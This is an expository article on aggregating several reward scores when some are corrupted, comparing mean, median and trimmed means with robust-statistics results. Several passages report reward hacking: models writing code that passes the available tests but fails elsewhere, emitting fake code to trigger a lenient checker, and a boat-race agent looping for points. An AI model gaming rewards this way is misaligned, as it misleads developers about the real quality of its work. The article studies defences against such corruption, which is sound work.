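# Combining noisy reward signals when some are corrupted: mean, median, trimmed mean and sorted weights

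## Reward signals, honest noise and corruption

A reward signal is a number that scores an output or action, and developers use it to train or select an AI system. The same piece of work often gets several scores. Three language models may grade one essay, or one erratic judge may grade it ten times. An aggregation rule combines these signals into one score. The mean is the usual choice. The median keeps only the middle score, while the trimmed mean discards some of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Both come from robust statistics, a field that has studied estimation from bad data since the 1960s. The best rule depends largely on what is wrong with the signals.

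### How developers use reward signals

An evaluator is any source of a reward signal: a person, a program that checks answers, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model. A reward model learns from human preferences to predict how good a response is. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training fits a score r so that the probability of preferring response a to response b equals σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), developers turned to automatic checks of correctness partly because models in training learned to exploit reward models.

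Evaluators also differ in how noisy they are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts human feedback, which is noisy and varies from person to person, with automatic checkers, which are nearly deterministic but usually measure only a narrow notion of quality.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, and an evaluator scores them. A common family of algorithms then computes an advantage for each response, A_i = (r_i − m)/s, where r_i is its score, m is the group's mean score and s is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Best-of-n selection, which involves no training, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both procedures favor high-scoring responses regardless of why their scores are high.

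Developers combine evaluators because averaging reduces noise and because a single judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers or for its own writing, affect every score it gives. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, call such a judge a single point of statistical failure, and note that panels of smaller, cheaper models have become a practical alternative to one large judge. Panels also serve as a check on training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the reward a model earned in training with the unanimous verdicts of three leading models from different families, to reduce the bias from any one evaluator.

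### Reward hacking

Gaming means raising a score without raising the quality behind it. Reward hacking is gaming in which training raises the reward while performance on the intended task falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit. It also cites models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples but instead listed each example's label, which the checker accepted.

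Let p be the share of responses that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Training raises p, but the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.50, reward rises by 60% but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 40%.

Moya and colleagues prove that when the checker is the only source of feedback, the training record cannot be used to tell an honest success from an error the checker accepted, because both leave the same trace. More scores from the same checker therefore do not help. A second evaluator with different weaknesses might help, because the two will sometimes disagree, but it is then difficult to decide what to do with the disagreement.

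### Honest noise, heavy tails and corruption

Suppose seven evaluators score a response out of 10. Six are honest and give 5.4, 5.7, 5.9, 6.0, 6.2 and 6.5. The seventh is corrupted and gives 10. The honest scores average 5.95, but all seven average 6.53, which is higher than any honest score.

The spread among the six is honest noise. Its errors centre on the truth, so scores that are too high or too low cancel in the long run. Heavy-tailed noise can also centre on the truth, but very large errors are far more common than with bell-curve noise. The mean still converges, but with more frequent bad misses along the way. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives the rates. Suppose we average n signals, each with variance at most 1, and want an error bound that the mean misses at most once in a thousand times. For bell-curve noise, the bound is of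 order √(ln 1000 / n). If nothing is known beyond the variance, it is of order √(1000/n), about twelve times as wide.

Scores out of 10 cannot have heavy tails, because no error can exceed 10. Heavy tails can be a problem for reward models, whose output may have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but warned that later sources of reward could differ.

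Corruption biases the reward in some direction, and averaging does not remove that bias. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* makes the same distinction: most learning methods allow for noisy rewards, but a corrupt reward need not be an unbiased estimate of the true one. In one of its examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game found that it could circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. Averaging over more laps would still have given a high score.

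Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on arithmetic problems with a checker whose errors they controlled. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result, even when the checker rejected half of all correct answers. Systematically rejecting one answer format also only delayed training, since the models learned to avoid that format. Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, nearly every response earned full reward by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with an error-free checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began to write imitation code with invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The pattern of the errors, not their overall rate, predicted these outcomes.

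A signal can become corrupt in at least three ways. The scored model may exploit a weakness in an evaluator, as in the "python" case. An evaluator may misreport, out of self-interest or because someone has deceived it. Software may also fail and return a default score. If a language-model judge refuses to answer, or produces text the program cannot read, the program may record a zero, a failure that Acharya and colleagues observed at rates from 0% to 33% depending on the judge and the dataset. A default zero lowers the score of a good response, which is the opposite error to an inflated 10.

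*Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves that any estimator that withstands adversarial corruption and uses no internal randomness also succeeds with high probability on heavy-tailed data. Corruption is therefore the harder problem, and robust rules don't need to treat heavy tails separately.

### Two models of contamination

The contamination rate, ε, is the fraction of signals that are corrupt, or the chance that each one is. Two models make this precise.

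In Huber's model, named after the statistician Peter Huber, each signal comes independently from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Here P is the distribution of honest scores, centred on the true value θ, and Q can be any distribution. Each evaluator's score independently comes from P with a fixed probability, and otherwise from Q. Acharya and colleagues apply this model to panels of judges. Q puts all its weight on 0 for a judge that returns zero whenever it fails, and near the top of the scale for one that gives every response a high score.

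The replacement model assumes a stronger adversary. All n signals start out honest, and the adversary inspects them and then changes up to εn of them to any values. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) calls this strong contamination.

The first difference is that a Huber adversary can only add bad scores, whereas a replacement adversary can also choose which honest scores to remove. In a set of seven scores, replacing a 5.4 with a 10 raises the mean by 0.66, compared with 0.50 for replacing a 6.5 with a 10.

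The models also differ in how many signals are corrupt. With ε = 1/7, the replacement model allows at most one corrupt score in a panel of seven. Under Huber's model, the number varies from one response to the next. No scores are corrupt about 34% of the time, exactly one is about 40% of the time, and four or more, a majority, are about 1% of the time. In a training run with a million scored responses, about ten thousand would have a corrupt majority.

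Huber's model suits software failures, which are mostly unrelated to the other scores. Optimisation is closer to the replacement model, because selection happens after scoring and favours responses that some evaluator happened to score too high. Neither model determines how large ε is. If several evaluators share a weakness, a single response can corrupt most of the panel's scores.

### Why half is the limit

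No rule can recover the truth from the scores alone once half of them are corrupt. As Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) explain in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, the corrupt half may be a shifted copy of the honest half. If three evaluators score a response near 5 and three score it near 9, either group could be the honest one, and the six scores are the same in both cases. Any rule that answers 5 is therefore wrong if the truth is 9, and vice versa. A corrupt majority is worse still, because it can imitate any set of honest scores.

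Davies and Gather (2005) prove the limit in *Breakdown and groups* for every shift-equivariant rule, meaning one where adding a constant to all the scores adds the same constant to the result. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all shift-equivariant.

1. Start with the honest scores 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8.
2. Corrupt the last three by adding a large number λ to each. Call this sample "up".
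3. Go back to the honest scores and subtract λ from the last three instead. Call this sample "down".
4. Adding λ to every score in "down" yields exactly the numbers in "up", in a different order. The two results must therefore differ by λ.
5. At least one of them then lies λ/2 or more from the result for the honest scores. Since λ can be as large as one likes, three corrupt scores out of six can push the rule arbitrarily far.

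Davies and Gather point out that a known range of scores offers a way around the theorem, because a rule confined to the range from 0 to 10 can never move infinitely far. This helps little in practice, since the rule can still be wrong by several points. Charikar and colleagues describe two more useful approaches. The first is to return a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate, but a list does not suit training well because training needs a single number. The second is to obtain a few verified data points and use them to choose among the candidates. The number of points required grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. For reward signals, this means having someone trustworthy check a small sample of responses.

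### Bias, variance and breakdown

Below one half, rules can be compared by the size of their errors. Let T be the score that a rule returns and θ the true value. The bias is the systematic error, E[T] − θ, where E denotes the average over many repetitions. The variance measures the scatter of the results around their own average, E[(T − E[T])²]. The mean squared error combines the two:

E[(T − θ)²] = variance + bias².

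A rule's efficiency measures its precision on clean data relative to the best rule, and equals the best rule's variance on that data divided by the rule's own. A rule with an efficiency of 0.8 needs 100 evaluators to match the precision that the best rule gets from 80.

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction m/n such that corrupting m of the n signals can push T arbitrarily far. For seven evaluators it is 1/7 for the mean and 4/7 for the median. Some authors instead define it as the largest fraction that a rule tolerates. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) therefore gives 0 for the mean, and its formula gives 3/7 for the median of seven. On a bounded scale nothing can move arbitrarily far, so the definition needs adapting, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes. The simplest approach is to calculate the breakdown point as if the scale were unbounded.

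The breakdown point is the corruption rate at which a rule fails completely. The maximum bias, B(ε), measures how far corruption can shift the rule's output at lower rates. It is the largest value of |E[T] − θ| that corruption at rate ε can cause, over all choices of Q, in the limit of infinitely many signals.

That limit matters because more signals shrink the variance and leave the bias from a fixed rate of corruption where it was. For the mean under Huber's model, the bias is ε(μ_Q − θ), where μ_Q is the average corrupt score. The number of evaluators does not appear in the formula. Suppose the response in the example truly deserves a 6, honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, and exactly one evaluator in seven always returns 10. The mean then behaves like this as the panel grows:

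| Evaluators | Corrupted | Variance of the mean | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.0196 | 0.3265 | 0.3461 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.0020 | 0.3265 | 0.3285 |
| 700 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.3265 | 0.3267 |

A hundredfold increase in cost reduces the error by less than 6%. Acharya and colleagues prove that the bias of the mean has no upper bound, whatever the size of the panel. Their proof requires unbounded scores, which can occur when faulty software outputs a number outside the scale. If the program forces every score into the range from 0 to 10, the bias of the mean cannot exceed 10ε.

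Better rules reduce this bias, but none removes it. Diakonikolas and Kane show why for honest noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Take two possible true values that differ by an amount of order ε, with honest distributions P₁ and P₂. An adversary can choose Q₁ and Q₂ so that (1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ and (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂ are the same distribution. Even infinitely many signals then cannot distinguish the two cases, so every rule must have an error of order ε in at least one of them. The unavoidable error is larger when less is known about the honest noise. If one knows only that its standard deviation is at most σ, the error is of order σ√ε, because a rare but honest extreme score may look just like a corrupt one. At a contamination rate of 1%, ignoring constants, the unavoidable error is 0.01σ for bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ and 0.1σ when only the bound on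 the standard deviation is known.

For bell-curve noise, Kamath writes the error of the median as the sum of a term of order 1/√n and a contamination term of order ε. More data reduces only the first term. The two are equal when n is about 1/ε², which is roughly a hundred evaluators at 10% corruption. Panels of language-model judges usually have three to thirteen members, so the choice of rule has to account for both terms.

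## Mean and median: lowest variance against lowest worst-case bias

The mean uses the exact value of every signal, while the median depends mainly on their order. When the noise in uncorrupted signals follows a bell curve, no unbiased rule has a lower variance than the mean. The median has the smallest worst-case bias in a broad class of rules. Both results depend on assumptions that real scores do not always meet.

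### Precision on honest scores

Suppose n honest signals have independent errors with standard deviation σ. The variance of their mean is σ²/n, whatever the shape of the noise.

The variance of the median depends on how densely the scores cluster around the true value θ. About half of the scores fall below θ, but chance makes that number vary with a standard deviation of √n/2. If f is the density of scores at θ, a short stretch of the scale of length d contains about nfd of them. To make up for a typical imbalance, the median has to move by (√n/2)/(nf), or 1/(2f√n). Squaring this gives its variance in large samples:

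1/(4nf²).

For a bell curve, the density at the median is f = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is πσ²/(2n), or about 1.57σ²/n. Its efficiency relative to the mean is therefore 2/π, or 64%, so 100 evaluators combined by the median are about as precise as 64 combined by the mean.

Using the median instead of the mean increases variance less in small panels. The National Bureau of Standards' *Tables Describing Small-Sample Properties of the Mean, Median, Standard Deviation* (1963) give the exact ratio of the median's standard deviation to the mean's as 1.160 for three signals, 1.198 for five and 1.214 for seven. The table below converts these ratios to variances, in units of σ². The last column, from the National Bureau of Standards' *Miscellaneous Studies in Probability and Statistics* (1964), is for uniform noise, where every error within a fixed range is equally likely.

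| Signals | Mean | Median, bell-curve noise | Efficiency of median, bell-curve noise | Median, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.449 | 74% | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.287 | 70% | 0.429 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.210 | 68% | 0.333 |

With bell-curve noise, the median of seven scores is slightly less precise than the mean of five. With uniform noise, it is no more precise than the mean of three, because the scores do not cluster around the centre.

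In a panel of even size, the median is the average of the two middle scores, which makes it more efficient. *Miscellaneous Studies* gives its variance as 0.215σ² for six signals, so adding a seventh evaluator reduces the variance by only 2%, compared with 14% for the mean.

The median tends to do better when the noise is sharply peaked. With double-exponential noise, which has a spike at the centre and long tails, the median's variance in large samples is half the mean's. The mean can still do better in very small panels. With three signals, it gives narrower 95% confidence limits than the median, according to the National Bureau of Standards.

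### One corrupted score

If one of n signals changes by Δ, the mean changes by Δ/n. Adding more signals reduces this change, but a large enough Δ can still move the mean by any amount. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

In the seven-evaluator example, the honest scores are 5.4, 5.7, 5.9, 6.0, 6.2 and 6.5, and the corrupt one is 10. The median stays between 5.9 and 6.0 whatever the corrupt evaluator reports. The next table shows what happens if more evaluators switch to 10, starting with those who gave the lowest scores.

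| Corrupt scores of 10 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.53 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 7.19 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 7.80 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8.39 | 10 |

As more scores are corrupted, the median rises through the remaining honest scores, then jumps when corrupt scores become the majority. Until then it stays within the range of the honest scores, but this is a weak guarantee if honest evaluators disagree widely.

*Short course on robust statistics* measures the effect of a single score with the influence function, the rate at which a rule's result changes as a small share of the signals moves to a given value x. For the mean, this is x − θ, where θ is the true value, so it grows without limit as x moves away from θ. For the median, under bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, it is about 1.25σ for any x above θ and −1.25σ for any x below. In a large panel of n signals, one corrupt score therefore shifts the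 median by about 1.25σ/n, however extreme the score is. A score within about 1.25σ of the true value shifts the mean less than the median.

### What a bounded scale changes

Clipping scores to a range from 0 to K limits the bias of the mean to εK, where ε is the contamination rate. More precisely, if the true value is θ, corruption can raise the mean by at most ε(K − θ) and lower it by at most εθ. For a response that deserves 6 out of 10, a contamination rate of 10% can raise the mean by at most 0.4 or lower it by at most 0.6.

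Clipping has to come before averaging. If the seventh evaluator in the example answers 1000, the mean is about 148, which clips to 10, whereas clipping that evaluator's score first gives a mean of 6.53.

A bounded bias can still change a decision. If two responses differ in quality by 0.3 points, an error of 0.4 in favour of the worse one reverses their order.

### The median's maximum bias

Corruption pushes the median furthest when all the corrupt scores lie on the same side of it. Suppose they are all high. The honest scores make up a share 1 − ε of the total, and the median then lies at θ + b, where the honest scores below that point amount to half of all scores:

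(1 − ε)Φ(b/σ) = 1/2.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Solving for b gives the maximum bias:

b = σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

The table compares this with the bias of the mean when θ = 6, σ = 0.4 and every corrupt score is 10.

| Contamination rate | Median's maximum bias | The same in points | Bias of the mean in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14σ | 0.06 | 0.40 |
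| 0.2 | 0.32σ | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.57σ | 0.23 | 1.20 |

The median's maximum bias reaches 0.97σ at a corruption rate of 0.4 and grows without limit as the rate approaches one half. Because this bias is proportional to σ, the median gives less protection when honest evaluators disagree more. If σ were 2 points instead of 0.4, the median's maximum bias at a rate of 0.1 would be 0.28 points, not far below the mean's 0.40.

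Corrupt scores can bias the median without being extreme. At a corruption rate of 0.3, corrupt evaluators who always answer 6.3 raise the mean by only 0.09 points but raise the median by 0.23, exactly as much as if they always answered 10. The median therefore protects better against large errors. But a group of evaluators who are all slightly too generous can bias it more than the mean, and a filter that removes obvious outliers would not catch them.

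### Huber's theorem

Peter Huber proved in 1964 that no shift-equivariant rule has a smaller maximum bias than the median. Martin and Zamar (1991) state the result for bell-curve noise in *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location* and note that it also holds for certain other symmetric distributions. The proof, outlined in *Short course on robust statistics*, uses two contaminated distributions that have the same true value but for which any such rule must give different answers.

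Set the true value to 0, and let f now stand for the whole density curve of the honest scores. It is symmetric around 0 and falls away on both sides. Let b be the median's maximum bias. The first contaminated distribution has the density

g(x) = (1 − ε)f(x) for x ≤ b, and g(x) = (1 − ε)f(2b − x) for x > b.

The right half of g mirrors the left half about b. The left half has area 1/2 by the definition of b, so the total area is 1. When x is to the right of b, 2b − x is closer to 0 than x is, so f(2b − x) ≥ f(x). Therefore g(x) is never below (1 − ε)f(x), and corrupt scores can account for the difference. A panel whose honest scores centre on 0 could thus produce g.

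Reflecting g at 0 gives a second distribution that is equally possible when the true value is 0. Because g is symmetric around b, its reflection is g shifted by −2b. A shift-equivariant rule therefore returns results that differ by 2b, although the correct answer is 0 both times. At least one result must be wrong by b or more, and the median is never wrong by more than b.

The theorem's construction fails if the honest distribution is lopsided or has two peaks. Its shift-equivariance condition excludes rules that use the ends of the scale or prior knowledge of plausible scores. The theorem also treats all evaluators alike, so it does not cover rules that give more weight to evaluators with a good record. It concerns only bias with infinitely many signals, not variance.

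Ignoring variance matters most in small panels. Martin and Zamar looked for the rule with the smallest maximum bias among those that reach a required efficiency. They found that accepting a maximum bias 10% above the median's raises efficiency from 64% to between 85% and 90%. Their solution is almost identical to Huber's compromise between the mean and the median, which chooses T so that the deviations x_i − T, each capped at ±cσ, sum to zero. A very large c gives the mean, and a c close to zero gives the median. Trimmed means are another compromise between the two.

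*Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) accounts for both bias and variance by looking for the cap that gives the shortest interval guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time. With 10% contamination, the best cap c is 0.79 for 20 signals and 0.34 for 500. With more signals, variance shrinks and bias dominates, so the best rule moves towards the median.

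They also ran a simulation in which larger samples gave more misleading confidence intervals, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. In each setting they generated ten thousand samples of bell-curve noise, placed a fraction of the values four standard deviations above the centre, and calculated ordinary 95% intervals using Huber's compromise with c = 1.345. With 10% contamination, the intervals contained the true value in 91% of samples of 20 but only 39% of samples of 200. With 20% contamination, the figures were 82% and 0%.

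### Tukey's mixture

Corruption can also increase the variance without changing the bias. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) describes an influential example that Tukey published in 1960. Most observations come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but a fraction ε comes from a second one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 3. Tukey wanted to know how quickly this mild contamination makes the usual estimates worse.

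With ε = 0.1, the average squared error of a single observation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the variance of the mean is 1.8/n. The density at the centre falls by less than 7%, because the wider curve is a third of the usual height there, so in large samples the variance of the median rises only from 1.571/n to 1.803/n. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, puts the efficiency of the mean at about 70% in this case and describes it as worse than the median. By these formulas, however, the two variances are almost equal at 10% contamination, and the median has the lower variance only above about 10.1%.

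The result depends heavily on the spread of the bad observations. If their standard deviation is 10 instead of 3, then even at 1% contamination the mean has a variance of 1.99/n, compared with 1.60/n for the median.

Gross errors at these rates were common in older scientific data. Hampel cites a check of medical records at one clinic that found 8% to 12% gross errors, and concludes that 5% to 10% is typical. These errors came largely from faulty measurement and copying, so the rates may not apply to language-model judges.

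There is less reason to abandon the mean when measurements are made carefully. Hampel reports that Harold Jeffreys analyzed nine long series of observations and found that careful measurements under uniform conditions have errors with moderately long tails. These errors resemble Student's t-distributions with five to nine degrees of freedom, for which the mean is 80% to 93% efficient. Even with five degrees of freedom, where the tails are longest, the mean's variance in large samples is about 4% below the median's.

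Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, warns against judging rules by their breakdown point alone. He considers it as foolish to insist uncritically on a value near 50% as to use uncritically a rule with a value below 5%. He also repeats Tukey's advice to calculate both a classical and a robust estimate, and to think hard when they differ enough to matter. In the seven-evaluator example, the mean and median differ by 0.53 points, more than one standard deviation of the honest scores, which would justify a closer look at the panel.

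### Skewed scores

The mean and median can also differ when every score is uncorrupted, because they estimate different quantities in a skewed distribution. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 5, while another earns 4 in 60% of attempts and 9 in the remaining 40%. The second model has a mean reward of 6 and a median of 4, so it ranks above the first model by mean but below it by median.

Here more attempts make the median worse. With seven attempts, it equals 4 about 71% of the time, and with many attempts it almost always does. If the goal is to maximise average reward, choosing by the median reliably gives the wrong model. Hampel makes the same point about incomes, saying that robust methods do not apply when you want the expected value of something that really does vary widely.

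The two targets can differ by at most one standard deviation. If μ is the mean of the honest distribution and m is its median, then

|μ − m| ≤ E|X − m| ≤ E|X − μ| ≤ σ.

The middle step holds because the median minimizes the average distance to the scores. An error of one standard deviation is still large, well above the 0.57σ that 30% contamination can cause under bell-curve noise.

Whether the difference between the mean and the median counts as an error depends on what the score should measure. Suppose most evaluators give a nearly perfect response 9 or 10, and a few honestly give it 5. The mean reflects those few objections, while the median gives the typical opinion. Huber's theorem doesn't help choose between them, because it assumes a symmetric distribution, in which the mean and the median are equal.

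The median of sums can also differ from the sum of medians. Suppose three evaluators score a response 2, 5 and 9 for accuracy and, in the same order, 9, 2 and 5 for style. The median is 5 for each criterion, which gives a total of 10. Adding each evaluator's scores first gives totals of 11, 7 and 14, with a median of 11. The mean gives 10.67 either way. A developer who applies the median to several criteria therefore has to decide whether to combine the evaluators or the criteria first.

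### Pass/fail scores

Many evaluators return only 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The mean of these scores is the share of evaluators that passed the response, and the median of an odd-sized panel is the majority vote. Votes of 4 to 3 and 7 to 0 for a pass both have a median of 1, although their means are 0.57 and 1.

This loss of detail can stop learning altogether. Suppose a model writes four responses to a prompt, and a panel of seven gives them four, five, six and seven passes. With the mean, the scores range from 0.57 to 1, and training favours the responses with more passes. With the median, every response scores 1, which is also the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

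Coarse rating scales cause a milder form of the problem. On a five-point scale, the sets of scores 4, 4, 5 and 4, 4, 1 both have a median of 4, but their means are 4.33 and 3.

A majority vote makes sense when there is a correct verdict and most evaluators can find it. If seven independent evaluators are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 87% of the time. The mean also gives this verdict, since a share above one half is a majority, but the median alone doesn't give the size of the majority.

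Corruption can also distort the median more than the mean on this scale. If six honest evaluators split 3 to 3, a corrupt seventh can move the median from 0 to 1 by changing its vote, which moves the mean by only 1/7. This can happen in large panels too. Suppose 10% of a panel is corrupt and always passes a response that 45% of the honest evaluators would pass. The overall share of passes is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.505, so the mean rises by 0.055 and the median switches from fail to pass. The median is much safer when honest evaluators largely agree. If 90% of them would pass a response and the same proportion of corrupt evaluators votes against it, 81% of the panel still passes it and the verdict is unchanged.

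## Trimmed means and the choice of how many scores to discard

The k-trimmed mean discards the k lowest and the k highest signals and averages the rest. With the n signals sorted so that x_(1) ≤ x_(2) ≤ … ≤ x_(n), it equals

T_k = (x_(k+1) + x_(k+2) + … + x_(n−k)) / (n − 2k).

Setting k = 0 gives the mean. The largest possible k gives the median, because it leaves only the middle score, or the middle two if the number of scores is even. Values in between have long been common outside AI. The benchmark interest rate Libor, for example, was the average of the middle 10 of 18 quotes.

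The breakdown point of the k-trimmed mean is (k + 1)/n. A small k keeps most of the mean's precision, but the trimmed mean can fail if more than k scores are corrupt. The best k therefore depends on how many scores are corrupt, which developers rarely know. Rules that discard scores at only one end belong to the wider family of sorted-weighted rules.

### Corrupt scores that survive trimming

If at most k signals are corrupt, every corrupt signal that survives trimming lies between the lowest and highest honest signals. Trimming removed k signals at least as high as any survivor. If the survivor is corrupt, at most k − 1 of the removed signals can also be corrupt, so at least one is honest, and the survivor is no higher than that honest signal. The same argument applies at the low end.

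The trimmed mean therefore stays within the range of the honest scores. In the seven-evaluator example, the six honest scores run from 5.4 to 6.5. With k = 1, the corrupt evaluator can move the trimmed mean from 5.84, by answering 5.4 or less, to 6.06, by answering 6.5 or more. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same evaluator can move the ordinary mean from 5.10 to 6.53.

As with the median, this protection is weak if honest evaluators disagree. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, study a server that combines reports from several computers, some of which may send arbitrary values. They point out that with three reports and k = 1, if a corrupt report falls between two honest ones, trimming leaves only the corrupt report. If two honest evaluators score a response 4 and 8, a corrupt third evaluator can set the result anywhere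 from 4 to 8.

In Wu and Shi's study, honest computers send different reports because they hold different data. Wu and Shi reduce this problem by converting each report to a common scale before trimming. The equivalent for reward signals would be to correct for each evaluator's usual strictness or leniency before trimming.

Wu and Shi prove that when reports may differ arbitrarily, the honest average cannot always be recovered, even if the reports contain no noise and the server knows exactly how many are corrupt. Suppose three evaluators answer 4, 6 and 8, and exactly one of them is corrupt. The honest average is 5 if the 8 is corrupt and 7 if the 4 is corrupt. Trimming gives 6, which is off by one point in both cases, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

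### Discarding too few scores

The next table applies each possible k to the panel of seven. The response deserves a 6. In the second column, one evaluator gives a corrupt score of 10. In the third, the evaluator who gave 5.4 also switches to 10.

| k | One corrupt score | Two corrupt scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 6.53 | 7.19 |
| 1 | 6.06 | 6.92 |
| 2 | 6.03 | 6.23 |
| 3 (median) | 6.0 | 6.2 |

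With one corrupt score, k = 1 removes most of the error. With two corrupt scores, one 10 remains and has a fifth of the weight, which pulls the average above every uncorrupted score. Setting k = 2 brings the average back into the range of the uncorrupted scores.

If m corrupt scores all lie at the same end and m is larger than k, then m − k of them remain among the n − 2k scores being averaged. As long as corrupt scores are a minority of the full panel, this is a smaller share than before trimming, so trimming too few scores is still better in this case than not trimming. But on an unbounded scale, the corrupt evaluators can still make the error as large as they like.

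Trimming one score from each end (k = 1) can fail on a panel of seven even if only one score in seven is corrupt on average. Under Huber's model, the number of corrupt scores exceeds k about 26% of the time for k = 1 and about 7% of the time for k = 2. These cases don't always cause a large error, because corrupt scores at opposite ends may both be trimmed.

### Discarding too many scores

Extra trimming makes the result less precise. The table gives the result's exact variance for seven uncorrupted scores, in units of σ², the variance of a single score.

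| k | Variance, bell-curve noise | Efficiency, bell-curve noise | Variance, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 100% | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 92% | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 82% | 0.259 |
| 3 | 0.210 | 68% | 0.333 |

With bell-curve noise, discarding two of the seven scores increases the variance much less than losing two evaluators would. The trimmed mean has a variance of 0.155, compared with 0.200 for the mean of five scores, because the discarded scores still help to locate the centre. This advantage disappears with uniform noise.

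Peter Bickel proved in 1965 how bad the loss can get in large samples. Let t = k/n be the fraction trimmed from each end. The variance of the trimmed mean is then

σ_c² / (n(1 − 2t)²),

where σ_c² is the variance of the honest scores after clipping the lowest and highest fraction t to the cut-offs. Clipping cannot increase the variance, so σ_c² is at most σ². The efficiency relative to the mean is therefore at least (1 − 2t)². For symmetric distributions with a single peak, the bound rises to 1/(1 + 4t), which is the exact efficiency under uniform noise.

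Trimming 10% from each end gives an efficiency relative to the mean of at least 64%, or at least 71% if the noise is symmetric with a single peak. For a bell curve it is 94%. Trimming 20% from each end lowers these figures to 36%, 56% and 87%. Without the single-peak assumption, the median's efficiency has no positive lower bound, because a distribution can have almost no scores near its centre. In *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location* (1975), Bickel and Lehmann compared three broad classes of rules and found that only trimmed means and certain other weighted quantiles are both robust and guaranteed to have high efficiency for every distribution.

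If the honest scores are skewed, trimming also changes the quantity being estimated. The model in the earlier example earns 4 in 60% of attempts and 9 in the other 40%, for a mean of 6. With many attempts, trimming 20% from each end gives 5.67, and trimming 40% gives 4. A second model that always earns 5 ranks below the first if less than a third is trimmed from each end, and above it if more is trimmed. Light trimming therefore keeps the correct order here, which the median reverses.

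*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) proves an error bound for trimmed means when the noise is light-tailed and the trimming fraction is at least as large as the contamination rate. One term in the bound grows with the trimming fraction rather than the actual rate of corruption, so trimming 20% to guard against 1% gives a much weaker guarantee. This is too pessimistic for symmetric noise, because extra trimming then doesn't shift the centre.

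Trimming somewhat more than the expected contamination rate can reduce bias. If all the corrupt scores are high and k equals their number, trimming removes the corrupt scores from the top but honest scores from the bottom, so the remaining average is too high. With bell-curve noise and 10% contamination, the maximum bias is 0.21σ if t is 10%, 0.16σ if t is 20%, and 0.14σ for the median. In their simulations, Wu and Shi trim five percentage points more from each end than their assumed upper bound on contamination, up to a maximum of 40%.

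### A guarantee for large samples

Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico proved in 2025 that a trimmed mean can handle both corruption and heavy-tailed honest noise. Their result uses the replacement model. To obtain a bound that fails with probability at most α, they choose

k = ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈ln(4/α)⌉,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first part allows for the corrupt signals. The second removes a few honest ones from each end, because heavy-tailed noise occasionally produces errors large enough to distort the average. If the honest signals have standard deviation σ, the error is at most

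Cσ(√ε + √(ln(1/α)/n)),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution.

The second term, the sampling error, is of the same order as the mean's sampling error under Gaussian noise, although the theorem assumes only a finite variance.

The first term is the bias from contamination. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives an example that explains the square root. Suppose the honest error is 0 with probability 0.96, +5 with probability 0.02 and −5 with probability 0.02, so its standard deviation is 1. An adversary who may change 4% of a large sample can replace nearly every +5 with 0. The sample then looks like honest data whose average is 0.1 lower, so any rule must be wrong by at least about 0.05 in one of the two cases. For a contamination rate ε, the same construction shifts the average by σ√ε/2.

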